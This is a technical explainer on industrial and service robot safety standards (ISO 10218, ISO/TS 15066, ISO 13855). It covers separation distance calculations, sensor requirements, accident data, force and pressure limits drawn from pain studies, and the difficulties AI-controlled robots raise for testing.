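In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview KEBA published a year before the standard came out, two of the automation company's product specialists asked whether the standard would lead to robots with single-channel safety. Such a design could need fewer parts and less wiring. But category 3 ensures that one fault does not disable the stop, even if the component data overstate reliability. A category 2 system depends much more on the accuracy of those data and on its tests finding a fault before someone needs the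 stop.

The other major change is that Part 2 now lists the safety functions of a robot application one by one and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions reproduces part of the list:

| Safety function | Status | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |
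| Enabling function | Mandatory under certain conditions | PL d or SIL 2 |

An enabling function lets a robot move only while a worker holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go or gripping too hard triggers a protective stop.

The default for the emergency stop is presumably lower because the emergency stop is a backup. This reasoning holds only if the emergency stop is sufficiently independent of the main safeguard. For example, if the scanner and the emergency stop button act through the same contactor, a welded contactor disables both.

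Designers can depart from the defaults only after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which means more documentation. Many will probably accept the defaults because they are easier to defend.

Sources disagree on whether the list is binding. IBF Solutions describes it as part of an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO's published contents pages label Annex C of Part 2, "Safety function performance requirements", as normative, so a designer must follow it to claim conformity. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) also lists it as normative. ISO labels Part 1's separate Annex C, "Safety functions", as normative too.

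The confusion may come from the neighbouring annexes in Part 2, which are both informative. Annex D covers the information designers need to provide about safety functions, and Annex E gives an example of how to determine the required level. The whole list may also have looked optional because designers can depart from a default. A designer who chooses a different level is still following Annex C if the standard's risk assessment supports that choice.

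### Lower requirements for small, weak robots

The 2025 edition also divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag). An industrial robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II.

The limits apply to what the arm can physically do without its safety functions. Otherwise a powerful robot could qualify for less reliable safety functions because those same functions were limiting it. If the base moves, its mass counts too, so most mobile robots, including the one in the warehouse, are in Class II.

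The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b or SIL 1. PL b permits a maximum PFH ten times that of PL d, and a single channel without tests can be enough. In *Changes to ISO 10218*, Taczała (2025), a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, expects such robots to handle test tubes, inspect light products or assemble small electronic parts, but warns that they can still be dangerous in poor working conditions.

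Ferraro and colleagues argue that the new class shifts work to the integrator. The manufacturer can sell a Class I arm with a PL b stop, but the finished application may require PL c or higher, depending on the tool and the task. The arm's class stays the same whatever tool it carries, so the integrator has to provide any additional reliability the application requires.

In one of the two arrangements the institute's researchers discuss, the protective stops of the arm and its tool form a single function. The arm reaches PL b and the tool PL c, so the combination reaches only PL b. Raising that level would mean changing the arm itself. An arm with a category 1 structure can reach PL c at most, but PL d or e would require tests or a second channel. An integrator who buys a finished arm can rarely make such changes.

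In the other arrangement, the integrator adds an external safety function, such as a PL d function that keeps the gripper from dropping its load. This function works independently of the arm's own stop, which remains at PL b. An integrator who needs a more reliable stop could add an external device that cuts the arm's power directly. An external function that keeps the arm out of a certain area would be harder to add, because it depends on measurements from the arm's own joints.

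The criticism is fair for high-risk tasks, though an integrator can avoid the problem by buying a Class II robot. The greater danger is that a buyer takes "Class I" to mean that the whole application is safe. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the standard could identify low-risk applications that are safe by design, perhaps by adding criteria to the three limits. They also call for research into when a Class I robot is the safer choice.

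## How separation from people is calculated and monitored

A stop function, however reliable, protects a person only if the arm stops before they reach it. The designer must therefore determine how far away people need to be when the stop begins. The simplest method is to calculate this distance once, for the worst case, and set a fixed zone of that size around the robot. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) can also adjust the distance while the robot works, because a slow arm requires less separation than a fast one.

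### Fixed zones

Robot standards distinguish four spaces. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its load could reach. Limiting devices reduce this to the restricted space, which the robot cannot leave. The operating space is the part of the restricted space the robot uses for its task. The safeguarded space encloses the hazard zones, and guards or protective devices protect people inside it.

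Suppose the warehouse robot stands at a packing station, and its arm, gripper and crate together reach 1.6 m. The maximum space extends 1.6 m in every direction. If a limit keeps the arm from turning backwards, the restricted space is the front half. The operating space, which is the part the task uses, may be only a small part of that half. An engineer can plot the operating space in advance for an ordinary task program. An AI controller may generate a motion nobody has seen before, so the designer has to place the safeguards around the restricted space.

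A limiting device can be a steel block that physically stops an axis, or a safety function that compares the measured position of a joint or tool with a set limit. The software limit is easier to adjust, but it only starts a stop when the arm crosses it, so the arm overshoots. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a robot along its overhead rail past a light beam that triggered a stop. When the robot was moving at 2 m/s, it stopped about 63 cm further along than when it was moving at a crawl. A designer has to set the limit further in to allow for the overshoot, or extend the restricted space to the point where the arm stops.

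Many robot cells detect people with a laser scanner that has two fields. The robot slows when someone enters the outer warning field and stops when they enter the inner protective field. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory cells in which the speed falls linearly between the two boundaries. If the protective field ends at 1.2 m and the warning field at 2.2 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is at 1.7 m. More elaborate rules are possible, but a linear one is easy for a safety assessor to follow.

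The fields on a mobile robot move with it and need to be longer at higher speeds. If the warehouse robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.28 m to stop from 1.5 m/s but only 0.18 m from 0.5 m/s. A field long enough for full speed would stop the robot whenever it approached a shelf, so the scanner stores several sets of fields, and the safety controller selects one according to the measured speed and direction. This selection is itself a safety function, because a short field gives too little protection at full speed. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, is the usual reference for these fields.

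As the robot drives up to a shelf, its scanner's field has to shrink until the shelf is outside it. The scanner then offers little protection to someone standing between the robot and the shelf, so the robot has to move slowly enough, or with little enough force, not to crush them.

### Adding up the distance

When someone approaches a moving robot, the gap closes in two phases. During the reaction time, the sensor detects the person and the controller issues a stop, but the robot is still moving at full speed. During the stopping time, the robot brakes. The person keeps walking throughout. The protective separation distance has to cover all this movement, with allowances for what the sensor cannot measure exactly:

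**S = K(T₁ + T₂) + vT₁ + B + C + Z₁ + Z₂**

- K is the person's speed and v is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T₁ is the reaction time and T₂ is the stopping time.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, for how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor responds.
- Z₁ and Z₂ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

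The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2 now requires the separation distance to be calculated for applications that use SSM.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The arm stops in 0.3 seconds and travels 0.15 m while braking. The three allowances add up to 0.26 m. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of 0.3 seconds, which might result from slower perception software.

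| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction time | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.15 m** | **1.67 m** |

With the faster sensor, the person's movement accounts for more than half the distance. Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both the person and the robot keep moving at full speed. A camera system can therefore need a larger zone than a less accurate scanner if it takes longer to process each image.

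Slowing the robot reduces the distance considerably. The next table uses the same allowances and braking force, which gives a deceleration of 3.3 m/s².

| Robot speed | Distance with 0.1 s reaction | Distance with 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.57 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.17 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.15 m | 1.67 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.18 m | 2.90 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the last increase in speed adds the most distance. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.42 m with the faster sensor, because the person covers 0.16 m during the reaction time and the allowances still apply.

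The calculated distance is only as reliable as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, calculates a distance of just 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, moving at 5 m/s. The calculation explicitly leaves out the intrusion allowance and the sensor's uncertainty. Its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers two cycles of the robot's control loop, but not the time a sensor needs to detect a person. It also assumes that the arm stops from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds and 50 mm, although under steady braking the arm would travel 250 mm in that time. Correcting the stopping distance alone raises the result to about 0.44 m.

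The speeds in the formula can be fixed maximum values or live measurements. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that industrial systems typically do not measure the person's speed. Assuming that the person always moves at 1.6 m/s makes the zone larger than necessary when they are standing still, but a system that relies on a measured speed of zero has to allow for the person starting to walk. The robot's speed is easier to measure. If an AI controller drives the arm, the calculation has to use the speed that a safety function measures or enforces, because the actual motion may differ from the planned motion. More advanced methods calculate every position that the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops.

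### What ISO 13855 supplies

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, whose third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over.

These exclusions matter because, in the example above, a person running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to react and stop, more than the entire 1.15 m separation distance. Employers can forbid running in a warehouse, but a hotel cannot rely on guests, especially children, to follow such a rule.

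Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula for the separation distance as S = K × T + DDS + Z. K is the approach speed, which is 2.0 m/s for hands and arms and 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. DDS is the reaching distance, the new name for the intrusion allowance, and Z covers other factors such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. S must be at least 100 mm. Because hands move faster than the body but only as far as the arm can reach, designers start with 2.0 m/s and may recalculate with 1.6 m/s if the result is more than 500 mm. The recalculated distance may not be less than 500 mm.

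Designers can calculate or measure T. According to Pilz, those who measure it must use the highest of ten results, because an average would leave too little room in about half of all stops.

The basic formula assumes that the hazard stays in one place. The 2024 edition also covers mobile machinery and unknown directions of approach, and Pilz describes an extra term, SM, for how far the hazard moves before it stops. For an arm that moves at constant speed until it brakes, SM is the speed multiplied by T, minus the distance saved by braking. In the example, SM is 0.40 m − 0.15 m = 0.25 m. The SSM formula gives the same total, from 0.10 m of travel during the reaction time and 0.15 m during braking.

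Pilz adds a small amount for a machine that is still accelerating when the sensor detects someone. This matters for an AI controller, which may speed the machine up at any moment. But the published formula does not appear to include the longer braking distance at the higher speed, so a designer should work from the standard itself.

ISO 13855 calls monitored separation "speed and separation control" and allows the safety function to change the machine's path as well as its speed. For industrial robot applications, the distance required by ISO 10218-2 takes precedence.

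### What makes a sensor acceptable

A sensor used for a protective stop has to meet a performance level like any other part of the chain, and IEC 61496 adds requirements for protective sensors that work without contact. ISO 13855 lists the following types:

| Sensor | Part of IEC 61496 |
|---|---|
| Light curtains and light beams | Part 2 |
| Laser scanners with flat or three-dimensional detection zones | Part 3 |
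| Cameras that watch a reference pattern | Technical specification 4-2 |
| Stereo cameras | Technical specification 4-3 |

A camera with a learned person detector is not on this list.

The manufacturer has to state the sensor's **detection capability**, which is the set of test objects it detects anywhere in its zone. A scanner that detects a 70 mm cylinder will detect a leg but may miss a hand. Detection capability also affects the separation distance, because a hand can reach further through a coarse light curtain than a fine one before the curtain responds. ISO therefore has separate rules for detection capabilities up to 40 mm, from 40 to 55 mm, from 55 to 120 mm, and above 120 mm.

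The response time used in the calculation must also be the maximum. If a camera system usually responds in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 0.3 seconds, the example requires a separation of 1.67 m at all times. Learned models running on shared computers can have occasional delays like this.

**Self-tests** have to find faults that would prevent the sensor from detecting people. A safety scanner typically checks that its laser still measures a known internal target correctly and that dirt has not blocked its window. If a check fails, the scanner stops the robot. An ordinary lidar may measure distances just as well, but an undetected fault can make it report that an area is empty when someone is there.

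A self-test cannot help when the sensor's position prevents it from detecting a person. A scanner at shin height detects legs but not an arm reaching forward above the beam, so the intrusion allowance has to cover that reach. Szabo and colleagues allowed 0.9 m around the person in their tests. Using 0.9 m instead of 0.26 m in the example would increase the separation distance from 1.15 m to 1.79 m, a larger increase than the slower perception software caused.

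People and objects can also block the sensor's view. The NIST researchers placed two scanners on opposite sides of the robot to reduce this problem, but one person could still hide another. They wrote software to find the hidden areas but did not connect it to the stop function. Their system also recorded a background of fixed objects and ignored the areas those objects occupied. If someone moved a conveyor without recording a new background, a person could enter the conveyor's old position undetected.

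### Tests on moving robots

Szabo and colleagues tested an early version of the SSM formula while NIST was helping to draft ISO/TS 15066. They pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform towards a robot that moved back and forth over about 2 m. Infrared cameras tracked the robot and the mannequin independently of the scanners. The robot passed if it stopped completely before the mannequin was 1.15 m away, a distance that represented the combined size of the person and the robot plus uncertainty.

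In the first test, the researchers assumed a walking speed of 2.0 m/s, a robot speed of 0.5 m/s and a reaction time of 0.41 seconds. This gave a fixed threshold of 2.15 m, and the robot stopped in time in every approach. The researchers then recalculated the threshold continuously from measured speeds. The robot passed at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it was still moving when the mannequin reached the 1.15 m mark.

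Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position may have caused the failure. Their published formula may also explain it. Its braking terms still use a robot speed of 0.5 m/s, from which the arm needs 0.1 seconds and 2.5 cm to stop. From 2.0 m/s, at the same deceleration, it needs 0.4 seconds and 40 cm. If the software used the formula as printed, it started the stop too late. The calculation also adds only 0.9 m for the size of the person and robot, although the pass mark was 1.15 m. Either mistake would be a systematic fault, which more reliable scanners and brakes could not correct.

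The prototype was not suitable for real use, and the researchers had not tried to speed up its communications. But the test shows why an integrator has to measure stopping performance at the highest speed the robot will use. The braking distance at that speed is four times as long as at half speed, so a robot that stops in time at half speed may not do so at full speed.

Later experiments measured distances to individual parts of the body. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a camera system located points on the person and measured their distances from points on the robot. The robot slowed when any pair came within 1.58 m and stopped when the person's head came within 0.85 m. This restricts the robot less than a single zone measured from its base, because a robot arm stretched away from the person no longer counts as close. It also introduces a new source of error, because the system may misjudge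 the position of a body part hidden by an object.

### What separation costs in production

A robot that stops whenever someone passes may be safe but too slow to be worth using. Two 2026 studies measured this slowdown in working factories.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that worked without a fence on an electric-motor production line in South Korea. The robot soldered cables into 108 motors in just over five hours, while workers came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors. A 3D lidar scanned the surroundings, and a neural network estimated which areas contained obstacles. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something entered an outer zone and stopped if something entered an inner zone.

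To compare methods, the researchers recorded the lidar data and robot motions during the production of ten motors. They then replayed the recording with different rules and calculated how much longer production would have taken than with no slowing or stopping.

| Method | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Stop when anything comes within 0.2 m of the worktable | 23% |
| Slow down in an outer zone and stop in an inner zone | 9% |
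| Stop zones around each part of the arm that grow with its speed | 11% |

The last method, which applies the SSM formula ten times a second, gives the fairest measure of the delay separation causes, because the two-zone method partly relies on the slowed robot being unable to hurt anyone it touches. On these figures, adjusting the distance to the robot's speed avoids about half the delay of a fixed margin. But ten motors are a small sample, and a replay cannot show how workers would have reacted to a robot that behaved differently. Kim and colleagues also describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, so the time savings depend on a sensor that a factory could not yet rely on for protection.

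Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, kept the certified scanner and changed only the size of its field. A larger field lets the robot move faster, but more people walk through it, and each one causes a stop and restart. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The most productive size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the robot cell is new.

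The researchers installed a camera in two working cells and recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software then replayed these movements against each permissible field and recommended the one that would cause the least lost time. In one cell, this reduced the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

A safety engineer had to review each recommendation before anyone changed the field, so a camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the scanner. Records of where people usually walk do not justify a shorter distance by themselves, because someone may step into a rarely used corner at any time and the robot must still be able to stop. The smaller field was acceptable only because it still met the separation formula.

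Two cells are too few to predict the gain elsewhere, and Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part. The participating firms were reluctant to change a safety system that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into operation. They think it could also be useful on mobile robots with arms, which commonly switch between fields anyway.

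### Accidents inside the safeguarded space

The separation formula applies to someone who walks up to a working robot from outside, but many accidents happen differently. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation while workers were doing something out of the ordinary, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The robot caught or crushed the worker in 52% of all cases and struck them in 36%.

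These figures are counts, not rates, because they do not include the hours people spent on each activity. Most of the robots were probably conventional factory machines, so the data cannot show how well SSM works. They do show that when production is interrupted, a safeguard designed for normal production must either remain effective or be replaced by another.

Lee and colleagues trace 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering dangerous areas. Better discipline might not have prevented them. If a proper stop interrupts production for several minutes, workers have a reason to reach in while the robot is moving. A protective field that causes many unnecessary stops can also tempt workers to bypass it.

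*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes early deaths that followed a similar pattern. In 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system was malfunctioning. A transfer vehicle that was still active struck and killed him. In 1981, the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada jumped over a safety fence to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have cut the power. Urada accidentally activated the robot, and his colleagues did not know how to turn it off.

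In 1984, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal instead of using the gate, which would have stopped the robot. The rear of the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar meant to keep people away from it, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. He had apparently considered the rear safe. ISO 10218-2 now has a separate clause on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space.

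A scanner that covered the whole area might have prevented the last two deaths, because it detects people however they get in, but it would not help if a technician had switched it off to work on the robot. Before maintenance, the technician has to disconnect the power and lock the switch so nobody else can turn the power back on. If the robot must move during the work, ISO 10218-2 provides for reduced speed and an enabling switch that stops the robot when released.

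If a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space, ISO 13855 requires additional protection against a restart. A second sensor can monitor the inside, and it needs no separation distance because the robot is already still. If the designer relies on a manual reset instead, the button must be out of reach of anyone inside, whether over, under, around or through the safeguard.

The warehouse robot has no fence and no fixed place for a reset button, so it usually resumes by itself once its scanners detect that the area is clear. If a worker climbs onto its base to free a jammed crate, the worker is above the scanners' beams, and the robot may start moving with the worker on board. Preventing this requires a sensor that covers the base, or a rule that the robot waits for a manual reset after a jam.

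## When contact is allowed: limits on force and pressure

Speed and separation monitoring is impractical when a person and a robot have to share a small space. In the earlier example, even an arm that was barely moving needed 0.42 m of clearance, so it could not hand someone a part. The alternative is power and force limiting (PFL), which permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

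A PFL robot usually needs three safety functions, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). The first limits the force or the torque in the joints, the second limits speed, and the third limits where the arm can go, mainly to keep it away from people's heads and necks. Padding and rounded edges also help. ANSI warns that even with these functions, the robot is not safe "out of the box".

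### Clamping, blows, force and pressure

ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a bench, and can keep pressing. In transient contact, it strikes a part of the body that can move away. People tolerate a short load better than a long one, so the limits for transient contact are at least twice those for quasi-static contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that.

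A robot might also hit a hand lying on a bench and pull back at once. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in their paper *ISO/TS 15066* that the 2016 specification distinguishes quasi-static from transient contact inconsistently, partly by whether the body part can move and partly by how long the contact lasts. This blow is quasi-static by the first criterion but transient by the second. DGUV's measuring procedure compares the initial peak force with the transient limit and any lasting force with the lower quasi-static limit. This determines which limit applies, but it does not provide a way to predict the force.

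Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit, and the robot must stay within both. Edges and corners usually reach the pressure limit first because they concentrate a small force on a small area. A padded surface may produce little pressure but still push hard enough to damage deeper tissue or knock someone over, so force needs its own limit.

### The pain study behind the limits

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured how much pressure people could take before it began to hurt. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study, which finished in 2014. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They tested 29 points on each person's body in three rounds.

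The measuring device, an algometer, pressed a square metal plunger with rounded edges against the volunteers' skin. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the plunger measured 14 by 14 mm and its force rose by 2 to 5 N per second. Supports such as vacuum mattresses held the volunteers still. The volunteers pressed a button as soon as the pressure became painful.

| Point on the body | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
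|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Tip of the index finger | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds. About three quarters of the volunteers felt pain below these limits, so a robot that meets them may still hurt most people slightly.

The force limits have a weaker basis. A presentation by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, distinguished limits verified on volunteers from unverified ones taken from the literature. The force limits belong to the second group, which helps explain why the 140 N limit for the hand is above even the 90th percentile for a fingertip. They are also meant for blunt contact over a larger area than the plunger's. The 50 N cap for Class I robots is below every force limit in the specification, but it is still almost twice the 90th percentile for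 the jaw muscle.

Pain usually begins well before injury, so it is a cautious but imperfect criterion. Ten volunteers developed small bruises, 16 in total over 12,047 measurements, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* counts a minor bruise as the onset of injury. The study also tested only slow pressing. At 5 N per second, the force takes almost 12 seconds to reach the fingertip median, whereas the force of a blow peaks within milliseconds. The higher limits for transient contact are therefore based on a scaling factor and other research.

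Age made little difference among the volunteers, but none was a child or older than 66. A frail person's skin or bones may break at a force that a healthy metal worker would hardly notice, and pain thresholds do not measure bone fragility. DGUV cautions that the results do not readily apply to sick people. ISO's specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), excludes non-industrial robots, so a hotel could not simply adopt its limits for guests.

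### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification uses a simple model to convert limits on force and pressure into limits on speed, because a robot can control its speed but cannot determine in advance how hard it will hit someone. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the model step by step.

A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The soft tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. After contact, the spring compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed as m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). By then, the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ is their reduced mass:

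**μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)**

The spring has absorbed this energy. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two amounts equal gives the highest permissible speed:

**v = F/√(μk)**

ISO defines the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the tool and workpiece. Suppose the warehouse robot is parked at a packing bench, and its arm has 16 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, including the gripper. Then m_R is 10 kg.

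*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the 2016 constants. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and the chest 25 N/mm and 40 kg. Both have a force limit of 140 N for lasting contact, which the table doubles to 280 N for the initial peak. For a trapped body part, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its effective mass, m_H, as infinite, which makes the reduced mass, μ, equal to the robot's mass.

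| Contact | Reduced mass μ | Stiffness k | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 10 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.32 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 8 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 10 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.56 m/s |

The permissible speed is higher for a free hand than for the chest because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. Trapping the hand reduces the permissible speed by three quarters. Trapping the chest makes little difference because, at 40 kg, it hardly moves on impact even when free. Wherever the arm could trap a hand, it has to slow to 0.32 m/s, about a third of the speed in the earlier separation example.

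The robot has to be slow before contact because it has almost no time to react afterwards. In this model, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) after contact, which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 18 milliseconds for the trapped one. Detecting the contact and braking can end the clamping but can barely reduce the first peak. This short time casts doubt on Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's proposal to let an arm move faster by controlling its motors so that it behaves as if it were lighter. The motors would have to respond within those few milliseconds, and the controller would become part of a safety function.

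Robots can regain some speed by combining both methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that rely on separation while people are far away and switch to PFL when someone comes close. It also criticises a rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. For a robot with an effective mass of 100 kg, the formula gives a force of 685 N on a trapped hand at that speed, more than twice the short-term limit.

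According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 uses the limits and method from the 2016 specification unchanged. That specification states that its values are expected "to evolve in future editions", so the constants may change when ISO finishes revising it.

### How well the formula predicts real forces

Kirschner and colleagues checked the formula on four commercial arms by driving them into a fixed measuring device that represented a trapped hand. The formula would have allowed about 1.25 m/s if they had treated the hand as free to move. They did not test that speed because they expected it to produce more than 500 N, the most the device could take.

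Treating the hand as immovable gave speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. With the device closer to the robot's base, all four arms still exceeded the 280 N limit, producing 289 to 427 N. Further out, they produced 228 to 292 N. The force from the Techman TM5, the arm with the highest reading, fell from 427 N to 292 N at the same speed when the contact point moved 20 cm outwards.

The formula cannot predict this difference because it uses half the moving mass, which is the same in every position. The mass a person feels depends on how the robot arm is bent and which way it is moving. A more detailed mass model, tested on one arm, underestimated the force by up to 133 N. For a trapped back or shoulder, the same method overestimated the force by more than 100 N, which would make the robot unnecessarily slow. The formula is therefore useful for choosing a starting speed, but not for showing that a robot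 meets the limits on a trapped hand.

### Measuring an installed robot

The integrator has to measure contacts on the finished installation unless reliable data already exist. DGUV's guide starts with the risk assessment, which identifies likely contacts, such as when someone reaches in to catch a falling part or leans over the bench to see what the robot is doing.

For each chosen contact, the tester puts a measuring device where the body part would be. A spring in the device simulates the stiffness of that body part, and for some regions a rubber pad simulates the soft tissue. The robot then runs into the device while sensors record force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. The tester may rely only on limits that safety functions enforce. If the ordinary control software limits the arm's speed, the tester has to switch that limit off or assume the highest speed the arm could reach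 without it.

A fixed measuring device is realistic for clamping, but it cannot move away when struck as a free arm or shoulder can. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies tests of contact force and pressure for professional robots in industry and services. For impacts, it provides for either a device with a movable measuring unit or a method of converting the results from a fixed one.

If the force is too high, the integrator can lower the speed or the force limit. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by adding padding or using a softer gripper.

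The result applies only to the contacts tested. DGUV calls for new measurements after a change of program or parts, and each kind of change can affect the result in its own way:

- **A heavier workpiece** increases the effective mass. If the warehouse robot's load rises from 2 to 10 kg, m_R rises from 10 to 18 kg. At an unchanged 0.32 m/s, the predicted peak on a trapped hand rises from 280 to about 376 N.
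- **A different tool** can reduce the contact area. A force of 50 N causes an average pressure of 100 N/cm² on half a square centimetre, but 500 N/cm² on a tenth of one. The 90th percentile for pain in a fingertip was 341 N/cm².
- **A new path** can bend the arm differently, bring it up to face height or take it past a shelf that could trap a hand.

Repeating the tests is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a suitable speed for one contact point and one body part. They estimate that three points and two body parts would take more than five hours, even without measuring pressure. For a factory that changes products every week, the testing time could cancel out much of the benefit of a flexible robot.

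### When an AI controller chooses the object

To run these tests, someone must know what the robot will carry and where. A robot with an AI controller, told to clear the packing bench, may pick up a roll of tape, then a steel ruler, then a box of screws, and move each along a path the controller has just generated. Nobody can measure every combination of object and path in advance.

The integrator can instead test the worst case within fixed bounds, such as the heaviest load, the smallest contact area and the highest speed. Safety functions can enforce some of these bounds whatever the model does. They can limit speed and force and keep the arm below shoulder height. They could also check the load's weight from the torque in the joints, if that measurement is reliable enough.

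The shape of the object is harder to check. None of the three usual functions can distinguish the flat side of a ruler from its corner, although the corner might exceed the pressure limit at a speed and force acceptable for the flat side. A camera and a learned model might recognise the ruler, but if the robot's permitted speed depended on recognising it, object recognition would become part of a safety function.

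One solution is to make the shape predictable, for example by having the robot carry only rounded plastic boxes or use a gripper that covers the edges of whatever it holds. This limits the pressure on a person but does not protect against other hazards, such as heat from the object. If the robot has to carry unfamiliar things uncovered, it can use speed and separation monitoring until it has put them down, and stop whenever someone comes too close.

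## Robots in public, at home and on legs

If the warehouse robot moves into a hotel lobby, it will share the floor with people who have never seen it, including toddlers. The hotel cannot train them or close the lobby while the robot works.

A robot must keep more distance from people who move faster. At 0.5 m/s, the robot in the earlier example needed 0.75 m of separation from someone walking at 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 3 m/s, the same formula gives 1.10 m, which in a narrow corridor would stop the robot almost every time someone passed. The alternative is a robot so slow and light that contact with it does little harm, but the industrial contact limits are based on a pain study that included no children.

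Instructions are also less effective in public. BSI's consumer guide to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, says manufacturers should provide clearly marked switches, warnings about weight limits and a detailed user manual. A visiting grandchild will not read the manual, even if the owner does.

For robots on pavements, the technical report ISO 4448-1 introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders". *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, contrasts this with other mobile robot standards, which derive the distance from how quickly the robot can stop. A fixed distance is easy for a city to check, but it protects people only if the robot can stop within it.

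### ISO 13482 and its revision

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and machines that carry people. ISO intends the standard for users of any age or capability. The standard has a large gap on contact. ISO (2014) acknowledged in the scope that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time.

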